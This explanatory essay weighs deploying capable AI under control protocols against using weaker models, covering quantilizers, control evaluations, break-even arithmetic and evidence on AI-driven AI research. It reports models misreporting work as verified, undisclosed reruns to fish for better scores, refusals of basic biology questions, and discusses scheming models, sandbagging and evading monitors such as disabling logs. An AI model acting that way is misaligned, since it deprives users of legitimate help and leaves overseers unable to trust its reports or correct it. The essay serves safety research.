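# Usefulness costs of control protocols compared with using weaker models

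## The choice between a capable AI under safeguards and one too weak to build optimizers

An optimizer is a system that searches for whatever scores highest on some objective. Route planners and chess programs are optimizers, but they cause little alarm because their objectives are narrow and they can do little besides print an answer. AI safety researchers worry about far more general optimizers. People rarely manage to write down everything they care about, and a powerful search tends to find plans that score well because of what the written objective leaves out. Some researchers also worry that an existing AI, harmless by itself, might cause the same problem by building a new optimizer as a convenient way to finish its task.

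A developer with that worry has two ways to get work out of AI. One is to deploy only models that the developer judges too weak to build optimizers. The other is to deploy a capable model under a control protocol, a set of checks and restrictions meant to keep the model from causing serious harm even if it tries. A weaker model does less, or does it worse, while safeguards use up money, time and part of the capable model's output.

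The idea of relying on weakness is easiest to understand in light of an older project that tried to make AI safe by limiting how hard it optimizes.

### Mild optimizers and quantilizers

A mild optimizer is an AI designed to pursue its goal only to a limited degree. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI told to paint one car pink, which should paint the car and then stop. The obvious design is a satisficer, an AI that accepts any plan above some threshold, such as a 95% chance that the car ends up pink. A satisficer permits mild plans but doesn't rule out extreme ones, because a plan that commandeers every resource on Earth to raise the chance to 99.999999% also meets the threshold.

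Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a more exact proposal, the quantilizer, a mild optimizer that picks at random from the best fraction q of a distribution of ordinary actions. *New paper* (2015), MIRI's announcement of her work, motivates the idea with an AI that is assigned to make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it crashes the market in the process.

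The construction starts from a base distribution p, which gives each possible action a the probability that, for instance, a competent person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to q, throws away the rest, and draws one at random from what remains. Its own distribution Q is therefore

Q(a) = p(a)/q if a is in the best fraction q, and Q(a) = 0 otherwise.

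An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it turns into a maximizer, an AI that always takes the top-scoring action.

The guarantee follows in one line. Let c(a) be any harm, zero or greater, that the utility function fails to mention. No action has become more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so

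E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a) = (1/q) E_p[c].

The expected cost of a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the cost function is unknown.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ordinary actions, one of which does $1 million of damage that the utility function ignores. Picking at random costs $1,000 on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten best actions. If the damaging action is among them, the expected cost is $100,000, which is 100 times the base figure and the most the bound allows; otherwise it is zero. A maximizer that ranks the damaging action first does $1 million of damage every time.

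Taylor also proved that the quantilizer gets the most utility of any rule that respects the bound for every possible cost function, as *When to use quantilization*, a later LessWrong post, explains. If a rule raises even one action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, the bound fails for a cost function that puts all the harm on that action.

If the base distribution has an average hidden cost of k, the guarantee still allows a quantilizer's hidden cost to reach k/q. In the example k is $1,000, so the worst case for q = 0.01 is $100,000, against $1,000 for plain imitation. Judged by the guarantee alone, quantilizing is worth it only if the best 1% of actions beat the average action by at least $99,000. *When to use quantilization* adds that the bound assumes hidden effects are only harmful. If ordinary actions also have large hidden benefits, a quantilizer may lose those benefits and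 keep the harms, and then only imitation still has a limit on its losses. The post leaves open whether any really important task meets the conditions.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* is more pessimistic about how useful the design would be. One could build a quantilizer by sampling many outputs from a model trained on human text and returning one of the best. Working at q = 0.01 takes around 100 samples and gains log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits of selection, where each bit halves the field of candidates. The post concludes that the result would be about as safe as a human and not much more powerful, and that pushing for more power weakens the guarantee. A commenter replied that maximizers are the right comparison, and that training a second model on the selected outputs might avoid the need for so many samples. Even so, quantilizers show the trade-off between safety and usefulness clearly,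 because a single parameter, q, controls both.

### Why a mild optimizer might still build a maximizer

Mildness is a property of how an AI chooses its actions. If a mild AI writes and launches another AI, the new system's code determines how it chooses, and nothing in the first AI's design makes the second one mild.

*Satisficers want to become maximisers* made at least an early version of this argument, in terms of self-modification. For any utility function U, the expected value of U is at least as high with an agent maximizing U as with an otherwise identical agent satisficing U, because the maximizer always makes the best decision and the satisficer sometimes does not. So a satisficer with a complicated plan for reaching its threshold can usually follow a simpler one by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer work out the details.

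A reader of that post gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 expected paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer, Sally would accept the 9 because it meets her target, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too low. If she rewrote herself as a maximizer before the toss, she would hold out for the 10, and her expected total would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

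Other commenters pointed out that an AI without access to its own code could build a maximizer instead, which is the version of the problem that matters for deployment. Arbital compares this to a human engineer who builds a machine to do a job because that takes less effort than doing it. Delegation looks mild if only the AI's own effort is counted, because that leaves out the effort the machine then puts in.

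One commenter objected that the conclusion comes from the definition, and that if the utility function itself stops rising at 9 paperclips, the AI has no reason to prefer being a maximizer. The reply was that such an AI is already a maximizer with a ceiling on its utility, and the two agreed that they were mostly arguing about words. A follow-up post, *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, describes a class of agents that do not seem to rewrite themselves this way because they maximize some function f(E(U)) of expected utility instead of expected utility itself. The tendency is therefore not a law about all possible designs, but it is a reason to distrust a mild design until someone has shown that the mildness carries over to what the AI makes.

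Quantilizers do better here than satisficers. According to Arbital, their key advantage is that they are not indifferent between staying as they are and building a more powerful optimizer. The size of this advantage depends on the base distribution. Suppose one in 10,000 actions in that distribution amounts to building a maximizer, and these actions rank highest because maximizers get results. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then builds one with probability 0.0001/0.01, or 1%. If the share is one in 100, such actions fill the entire top fraction and the quantilizer builds a maximizer every time. The formal bound holds in both cases, but it is a multiple of the risk already in the base distribution. Human programmers routinely write search procedures and train models, so a base distribution drawn from their working habits is unlikely to leave such actions out.

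The factor 1/q applies to a single draw, so it can compound over long tasks. If an AI quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.5, the factor is 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024, when the harm depends on the whole sequence. It stays at 2 when harms just add up from step to step. A computer program is a clear case where the sequence matters, since the program can be dangerous even if no single line looks dangerous. Quantilizing over complete plans restores the single factor of 1/q, but the AI then has to generate and compare complete plans, which is much more work.

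### Relying on weakness, and the case against it

Arbital states that a seemingly mild satisficer would stay mild provided that its thinking runs on fixed algorithms that do not maximize and it constructs nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator. A developer could try to enforce both conditions by design, but a simpler way to meet the second is the weaker-model option, which uses an AI that cannot build anything more complicated. The developer then no longer has to prove anything about what the AI's creations would do, because they would be too simple to be a concern.

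The objection to using an AI too weak to build optimizers is that it may not be worth having. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, makes this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, where he calls it the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff. He writes that a sponge does nothing dangerous, but it also does not stop another company from building a lethal AI six months later. He thinks the first developer with a powerful AI has to use it for one task large enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one, and that no system that is safe because it is weak could do such a task. On his view, any AI that could do it could also do enormous damage, so its safety would depend, like a nuclear reactor's, on design features that someone has to keep working.

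That argument sets a very high bar for usefulness, because it counts a weak AI as useful only if it can solve the whole problem of dangerous AI. An AI that fails this test can still be useful for writing reports or fixing software. Yudkowsky's evidence that no suitable task exists for a weak AI is largely that people have looked and nobody has named one, which is suggestive but not proof. For a developer with ordinary jobs to do, "useless" is too strong a word, and the question is how much value the developer loses by using a weaker model.

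A narrower form of the dilemma is harder to avoid. MIRI's essay argues that abilities generalize, so nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Building an optimizer takes programming, running experiments and planning over many steps. These abilities are also a good part of what customers pay for, so a model without them is less useful. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* raises a related doubt about removing only the dangerous abilities. It opens with a developer who believes that a cheap, highly intuitive text model is harmless because it has a few deliberate deficiencies, and it prompts the reader to question that belief.

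The quantilizer literature gives some support to the case for using a weaker AI. According to *When to use quantilization*, plain imitation of people is the only setting that limits losses even when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad. An AI that imitates people could still work much faster than they do, which has commercial value, although according to the post it probably couldn't think better than they do. Some useful jobs also don't require broad ability. A model that was good only at writing code could still get through many experiments in a week, but it might also be able to write an optimizer, which is the red-and-blue-car problem again.

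### Using a capable model without trusting it

The alternative does not require the AI to be incapable of harm. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models*, a post that credits its central point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, considers the possibility that a model only pretends to share its developer's aims while it waits for a chance to act on its own. An untrusted model is a capable model that might act against its developer, so safety must not depend on its good intentions. A trusted model is one that the developer is confident will not act this way. The post argues that the only reliable way to gain that confidence at present is to test whether a model is capable of the strategic thinking this deception requires. Models that fail the test are trusted because they lack this ability, so trusted models end up being the weaker ones.

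The developer has a capable untrusted model, a weaker trusted model that is very cheap to run, and a limited supply of people, who are trustworthy but expensive. A control protocol uses the weaker model and the people to check or restrict what the capable model does. A control evaluation tests such a protocol by measuring how safe and useful the deployment stays when the testers assume that the capable model is hostile. *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* reports that similar protocols improved safety in such a test, but warns that sufficiently clever models might still defeat them.

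The protocol reduces usefulness in four ways. Monitors use computing power and add delay, on harmless tasks as much as on harmful ones. False alarms hold up good work, because any monitor strict enough to be useful will flag some harmless tasks. Human review takes skilled people's time, and they can review only so many tasks in a day. Deferral gives a task to the weaker model when the capable one is not allowed to do it or has produced work that looks suspicious, and the weaker model may do the task badly or fail.

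If these four together take away less value than switching to the weaker model altogether would, the capable model under safeguards is the better choice.

### Too weak to build is a different test from trusted

Both options use weak models, but they need different kinds of weakness. The weaker-model option depends on what the model can build, while a control protocol depends on whether its trusted model might turn against the developer. A model can therefore be suitable for either option and unsuitable for the other.

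A modest coding model that cannot plan a deception qualifies as trusted. If asked for a better delivery schedule, it may well write a program that searches for the highest-scoring schedule, which is a small optimizer. Given enough computing power and a standard software library, it might set up the training of a much stronger one, without any ill intent. Such a model is fit to serve in a control protocol, but a developer who has chosen to rely on models too weak to build optimizers should not deploy it.

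A model too weak to build optimizers may still be unfit to check another model's work. One commenter on *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* noted that language models learn from human writing, and that people constantly conceal their aims from one another. A model might therefore learn deceptive habits by imitation, well before it could reason its way to them. It could then mislead its developer even if it lacked the engineering skill to train a new AI. Another commenter doubted that the test for trust would stay reliable as developers train models to plan over many steps, since the test assumes that a model has to think its deception through in one go.

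The post's author explained in the comments that a model can also have good aims and still be "untrusted", because it is capable enough that it could be hiding bad ones without anyone knowing. The author put the chance at less than 50% that this sort of deception becomes a notable problem before AI makes human labour obsolete. A developer who adopts a control protocol loses some usefulness every working day, including in the quite likely case that the model was never hostile.

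Both tests apply when a protocol defers work to a trusted model. Suppose the capable model may not touch a certain piece of machine-learning code, so a trusted model does the task instead. The developer can be confident that the trusted model will not sabotage the work. But if it is skilled enough to write an optimizer, it might still create something dangerous, so the developer has to check its output for that as well or withhold such tasks from both models.

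## Measuring both options on one scale

To compare a weaker model with a capable one under safeguards, a developer needs to know how much useful work each option delivers and how likely each is to lead to serious harm. Researchers who run control evaluations already measure both for control protocols.

### What a control evaluation reports

*How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a control evaluation as a game between two teams. A blue team sets up monitors and other safeguards, and a red team designs a hostile model that tries to get around them. AISI's *Introducing ControlArena*, which announces a software library for such tests, distinguishes main tasks from side tasks. A main task is legitimate work, such as updating the settings of a company's cloud servers. A side task is a harm the model attempts along the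 way, such as turning off the logs.

Usefulness is the success rate on main tasks while the safeguards are running. Safety is the chance that no serious harm gets through. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) expresses the risk as

P(unacceptable outcome | AI will scheme),

where scheming means secretly working against the developer. Safety is one minus this probability. The first control evaluation, which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues published in December 2023, found that a protocol could keep more usefulness than the weaker model offers alone even when people reviewed only a small share of the outputs.

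It is easy to forget that the protocol's risk estimate assumes the model is hostile. Suppose a protocol leaves a 2% chance of serious harm if the model is hostile, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that it is. The overall risk from a hostile model is then 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%. A developer who compared the 2% with an unconditional estimate for the weaker model would overstate this risk tenfold.

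In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research, writes that the group's control research has defined usefulness, unlike safety, on the assumption that the model is not scheming. Usefulness is the expected value of the deployment in that case. If the model is hostile and a monitor catches it, the developer will probably halt the deployment, investigate and retrain, and neither the safety measure nor the usefulness measure includes the work lost in the meantime.

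The safety figure also has to cover the whole deployment, because small per-task risks accumulate. If each task independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one serious harm over 100,000 tasks is about 9.5%.

A developer worried about optimizers also has to list them as harms, even those a model builds without ill intent. If the testers look only for deliberate attacks, they could count a solution that contains a dangerous optimizer as a success on the main task, which would raise the usefulness score.

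### The frontier, and why the risk should be equal

A developer can make most protocols stricter or looser, for instance by changing how suspicious an output must look before a monitor flags it. The usefulness and risk at each setting can be plotted as a point on a chart. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* similarly plots AI systems' performance in unfamiliar interactive environments against their cost per task.

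Suppose one protocol keeps 95% of the capable model's value with a 5% chance of serious harm, a second keeps 80% with a 1% chance, and a third keeps 75% with a 2% chance. Nobody has a reason to choose the third, because the second is both safer and more useful. The safety-usefulness frontier is the set of options that remain after removing all such inferior ones. Moving to a safer option on the frontier always means giving up some usefulness.

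The weaker model, deployed alone, is one more point on the chart. If it delivers 60% of the capable model's value with a 1% risk, the fair comparison is with the second protocol, which delivers 80% at the same risk. The first protocol delivers 15 points more than the second, but with five times the risk.

Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, makes this kind of comparison with a simulated AI assistant that handles disputed payments. Lim sets a target failure rate and looks for the arrangement that meets it with the least loss of usefulness. Restricting the assistant's tools cut the rate of catastrophic failures from 4.48% to 0.60%, but task success fell from 84.51% to 60.06%, or about 71% of its former level. Only the restricted assistant would meet a 1% target.

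A target for safety alone can reward an assistant that does very little, so Lim also applied a stricter test that requires at least 75% task success, which the restricted assistant fails. The simulation covered 20 combinations of logs, tools and other access that a company might have to a model it rents from a vendor. Some protocol could meet both targets in 90% of these combinations when the simulated assistant was honest, but in only 35% when it chose failures that were hard to see. All of these numbers come from one author's synthetic simulation, in which a "catastrophic" failure can be as mild as wrongly holding a payment, so they illustrate the method and are not estimates for real deployments.

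One could instead allow the risks to differ and subtract the expected harm from each option's value. If serious harm would cost $1 billion, an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk adds $1 million in expected harm. But the result depends almost entirely on the $1 billion estimate, and nobody knows what a dangerous optimizer would cost. If both options carry the same risk of equally bad harm, the expected harm cancels out and the comparison doesn't need that estimate.

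The weaker model is harder to place on the risk axis because its safety rests on what it cannot do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this kind of argument an inability safety case. A model with bad aims has a reason to do poorly on purpose in tests of its abilities, so the weaker model's risk depends on the chance that the developer has underestimated it. If the developer is 99% sure that it cannot build a dangerous optimizer, the remaining 1% is an upper limit on that risk, since a model that could build one might never do so. The comparable figure for the capable model is its overall risk, which is the risk from hostile behaviour (0.2% in the earlier example) plus the chance that it builds an optimizer by accident.

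Newer models can change where both options fall on the chart. *Safety tax functions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the investment needed for safety as a function of the technology's capability. On that view, a protocol's result for one model may not hold for its successor, so the developer has to measure again.

### The break-even rule

Let V_C be the monthly value of the capable model without safeguards, V_S its value with them, and V_W the value of the weaker model, all after costs. At equal risk, the capable model under safeguards is the better choice if

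V_S > V_W.

Dividing both sides by V_C gives

V_S / V_C > V_W / V_C.

Retained usefulness is the capable model's value under safeguards divided by its value without them, V_C. The capable model under safeguards is more valuable than the weaker model when retained usefulness exceeds V_W / V_C, where V_W is the weaker model's value. In dollars, this means the safeguards must cost less than the capability gap, V_C − V_W, which is the value lost by using the weaker model instead of the capable one without safeguards.

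This example applies the rule to a deployment with invented numbers. The developer receives 100,000 tasks a month, and each completed task is worth $50. The capable model completes 80% of the tasks and costs $2 per attempt. The weaker model completes 50% and costs $0.50 per attempt. A failed task earns nothing, but the developer still pays for the attempt.

| Per month (illustrative) | Capable model, no safeguards | Weaker model |
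|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Tasks completed | 80,000 | 50,000 |
| Value at $50 each | $4.00 million | $2.50 million |
| Cost of running the model | $0.20 million | $0.05 million |
| Net value | $3.80 million | $2.45 million |

The capability gap is $1.35 million a month, because the capable model completes 30,000 more tasks, worth $1.5 million, but costs $150,000 more to run. The break-even point is the weaker model's net value divided by the capable model's, which is $2.45 million/$3.80 million, or about 64.5%. If the weaker model and the protocol carry the same risk, the developer should use the capable model as long as the protocol preserves more than 64.5% of the capable model's net value. This allows up to $13.50 per task for monitors, false alarms, human review and deferral combined.

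The weaker model's low price has little effect on this result. Real price differences can be larger than the example's. OpenAI, for instance, claims that two smaller versions of GPT-5.6 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a test of long professional workflows at about one-sixteenth of the cost. But even if the weaker model in the example were free, the break-even point would rise only to 65.8%. If it completed 60% of the tasks instead of 50%, the break-even point would rise to 77.6%.

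The result is much more sensitive to the choice of tasks, which is a problem for anyone who takes a figure for retained usefulness from a published control evaluation. AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks researchers to choose main tasks on which weaker models do much worse than the best ones, to rule out protocols that just use the trusted model. That makes sense for testing protocols, but it builds a large capability gap into the test. If the weaker model completed only 20% of the test tasks, the break-even point at the example's prices would be 25%, and a protocol that retained 60% of the capable model's value would be much better than using the weaker model. On the developer's own tasks, where the break-even point is 64.5%, a protocol with the same retained usefulness would be worse than using the weaker model.

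### What task success leaves out

A safeguard can make a developer less productive without lowering the success rate, most plainly by causing delay. If every task waits for a check and then succeeds, a control evaluation that counts successes will show no loss. Redwood Research offers another definition of usefulness that does count delay. It compares the developer's rate of progress with what that rate would be if the developer ignored the danger from its own AI. At 80% of that rate, a ten-month project takes twelve and a half months, even if the model fails no more tasks.

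A test shows the effect of losing tool access only if it includes tasks that need the tools. Lim's simulated assistant had such tasks, so its success rate fell when it lost the tools. A developer who blocks internet access and then tests the model on self-contained programming problems will see no loss of usefulness until someone later asks the model to install a software package or look up a change in the law.

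The success rate also leaves out staff time and most other costs. Lim kept a separate cost measure that included monitoring, human review, logging, delay, assurances from the model's vendor and the remaining losses from incidents. These costs are not expressed in money, so one cannot subtract them from the value of completed tasks. In a real deployment, many of them would be wages. Reviewers' wages are fairly easy to count, but it is harder to count the time engineers spend explaining a flagged change, asking for permission or finding a way around a restriction.

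A success rate also misses work that nobody attempts. It is a fraction of the tasks that reach the model, so a task that users stop submitting drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. The launch of Claude Fable 5 shows how this can happen, although its safeguards were meant to prevent misuse, not to contain a hostile model. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reports that the model redirected conversations on sensitive topics to an earlier, less capable version of Claude. Anthropic said that it had initially needed to block most queries about biology work. One user posted a refusal to a basic question about mitochondria, and a cancer researcher reported that the model would not answer him at all. People who meet such refusals may stop asking, and a measure based only on the questions the model still receives would not count the lost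 work.

In the illustrative deployment, each task sent to the unrestricted capable model is worth an average of $38 after costs. If safeguards discouraged users from submitting 5,000 tasks a month, the developer would lose $190,000 a month, even though the success rate would stay at 80%. The illustrative deployment omits this loss because it assumes that users still submit all 100,000 tasks. This assumption favours the control protocol.

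### A developer with a limited safety budget

Under the break-even rule, a developer starts from a level of risk and looks for the most useful option. Real developers may instead decide how much usefulness they are willing to give up and accept whatever level of safety results. Shlegeris calls this the safety-usefulness tradeoff model. Within that limit, the developer chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can either invent measures that reduce risk more for the same loss of usefulness or persuade the developer to accept a larger loss.

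A limited budget can rule out the weaker model before the break-even rule applies. Suppose the developer in the illustrative deployment will give up at most 10% of the capable model's value, or $380,000 a month. Switching to the weaker model costs $1.35 million a month, about 35.5% of that value, which exceeds the budget. The developer will therefore deploy the capable model with $380,000 worth of safeguards, even if the weaker model would have been the cheapest way to reach an acceptable level of risk.

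Shlegeris describes two situations in which developers might behave this way. In the first, the developer shares the safety advocate's values and beliefs but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and it would be disastrous if that competitor took the lead. Safety and usefulness can then both be measured as chances of avoiding catastrophe. Safeguards make the developer's own AI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but by slowing the developer down they may make it more likely that someone else's will. A safeguard that lowers the first risk by two percentage points and raises the second by three makes catastrophe more likely overall, so even someone who cares only about preventing catastrophe would reject it.

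In the second situation, the developer cares less about the danger, but the people who do care have some leverage, perhaps because they are valuable employees who could quit. The developer agrees to safety measures up to some total cost. If the employees can choose the measures, they will choose the ones that reduce the danger most for that cost.

The budget might be very small. In an earlier post, *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris imagines ten worried employees at a careless AI company who get about 3% of its computing power and cannot make anyone else's work harder, because the company would cancel any measure that did. In the illustrative deployment, 3% of the $200,000 monthly bill for running the capable model is $6,000, or six cents a task. Some commenters thought even this was too optimistic. One put the likely share of computing power nearer 0.3% and argued that almost no useful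 measure leaves everyone's work unaffected, though monitoring that runs after the fact might come close. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Shlegeris said he could list some 40 measures that together would probably remove much of the danger from misaligned AI. None of them seemed very hard, but he had sharply lowered his estimate of how many of these measures AI companies would have the time or appetite to carry out.

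Shlegeris also explains that the model fails when its assumption that whoever is pushing for safety has accurate beliefs about which measures work does not hold. If the pressure comes from employees who have not thought much about safety, the company will adopt whatever calms them with the least sacrifice. Outside risk assessors have to focus on points they can justify to their audience. Legislators have to name particular measures in advance and prefer ones that an inspector can verify, and companies may lobby to change the text. In all these cases, the company may spend a great deal on safety and still end up far from the frontier, so a larger safety budget does not reliably reduce risk.

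A law that capped the yearly chance of an AI takeover would restore the efficient trade-off, because companies would look for the cheapest way to stay under the cap. Shlegeris doubts that any government will pass one. He expects the actual risk to be about 10% or 20% a year, and thinks a government that believed this would take much more drastic action than setting a cap.

He considers these cases of outside pressure plausibly more important than the simple bargain, and suggests that in them advocates should judge a measure by its political feasibility, which depends only partly on the burden on the developer. This could favor either option. A ban on deploying models above a certain level of ability might be easier to explain to a legislator than a protocol with a dozen settings, even when the protocol would deliver more value at the same risk. But Shlegeris values control partly because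 outsiders can check it more reliably than they can check whether a model has good aims.

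## What is lost by using only weaker models

In the illustrative deployment, the weaker model completes 50% of the tasks and the capable one 80%. The gap between two real models depends on how weak the weaker one has to be, and that depends on what "build an optimizer" means. The term "optimizer" covers both a ten-line program that tries random delivery routes and keeps the shortest, and a new AI more powerful than any that exists today. A developer who wants a model that cannot write the ten-line program needs a far weaker one than a developer who only wants a model that cannot build the new AI.

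The developer could set the capability limit in at least three places. It could require a model too weak to write a simple search or training program, too weak to improve the training of a real model, or too weak to build a successor to the best existing AI with little human help. Most of the evidence comes from AI companies' reports about their own models, especially Anthropic's reports about its Claude models. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that public knowledge depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

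### Writing a simple search or training program

A basic search program starts with a candidate answer, changes it at random, keeps the change if the score goes up, and repeats. A programmer can write one in a few minutes. A program that trains a small neural network isn't much longer, because free software libraries provide most of the code.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI's growing part in AI research, gives Claude Opus 3 a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. This suggests that Opus 3 could probably write a basic search program, at least on some tries, though that is an inference and not a test result. If so, a model that couldn't do this would have to be weaker than the best models of early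 2024. Models soon went well beyond that level. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered it fifteen months later.

This line is much stricter than it needs to be to address the worry about optimizers, because it also rules out harmless route planners. A training program becomes dangerous mainly through the computing power and data behind it, and a developer can withhold both from a model that knows how to write the program. But the developer is then no longer relying on weakness alone, because withholding resources is the kind of restriction a control protocol imposes. It also makes the model less useful for any job that needs those resources.

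### Improving the training of a real model

Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to the essay, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

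Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with and without certain safeguards, corrects these scores. Earlier runs used whatever processor was free, so part of the measured speed-up came from the hardware. In June 2026 Anthropic repeated the test on a single type of processor, with roughly 30 trials per model.

| Average speed-up of the training code | Figure from the earlier system card | Re-run, June 2026 |
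|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61× |

According to the essay, the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and the useful comparisons are between models, or between a model and a person, on the same code. These multiples therefore don't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 50 or 70 times faster. Opus 4 already roughly matches what a skilled researcher achieves on the same code in half a day or a day. It is also the oldest model in the re-run, so a developer who wants a model clearly below this standard has to look at models from before May 2025, for which the re-run has no scores.

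Opus 4.8 averaged 32.64 times, far below its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that it typically made one round of follow-up improvements, judged the result good enough and stopped. Its strongest attempts came close to Opus 4.7's strongest, so the average understated what it could do. A developer who relies on a model's weakness needs to know how well it does on its best attempt, not just on average.

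Speeding up code towards a fixed goal is also a narrow kind of improvement, and inventing a better way to train models is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used to test whether models can do this. Epoch gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on specialised AI chips, without internet access, to find a training technique as good as one from a recent human-written paper that neither had seen. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% of the paper's gains on a generous reading, but its method slowed training down, and at equal running times the part that counted reached only 15%.

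Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and neither model's write-up properly disclosed them. Newer models whose training data probably included the paper still didn't match its results. By this standard, even some of the strongest public models of mid-2026 were too weak to improve training without help.

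One of Anthropic's experiments suggests the opposite. Its agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between a known performance floor and a known ceiling. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. InnovationEval covers only one human invention, so neither result settles the question. Together they suggest that success depends a lot on whether the problem has a score that is easy to improve and hard to game.

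In real companies, people and models improve training together. OpenAI's account of its own research, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. If help of this kind counts as improving a real model, the leading models can already do it, but there is only weak evidence that any public model can do it without people.

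### Building a frontier successor with little human help

A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for automated AI research that is close to this line. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 met neither condition, mainly because its staff had used the model extensively and did not find it close to replacing them, especially the senior ones.

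The system card supports this with mistakes from a sample of 886 everyday uses. In 41 of them Claude stated an unchecked guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In one case it told a user that a reporting tool was "verified end-to-end" without having run it, and the tool failed as soon as the user tried it. METR tested an early version on 38 of its hardest software tasks and believed the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR also wrote that the tasks were not hard enough to put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

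In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4, "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February, and AL5 for none of it. Anthropic reported these figures itself, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

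In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought that the report's staff survey provided little evidence and that its argument overlooked the chance of a large acceleration well before full automation. In August, Anthropic still did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

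METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a central estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that on her reading Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Readers can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

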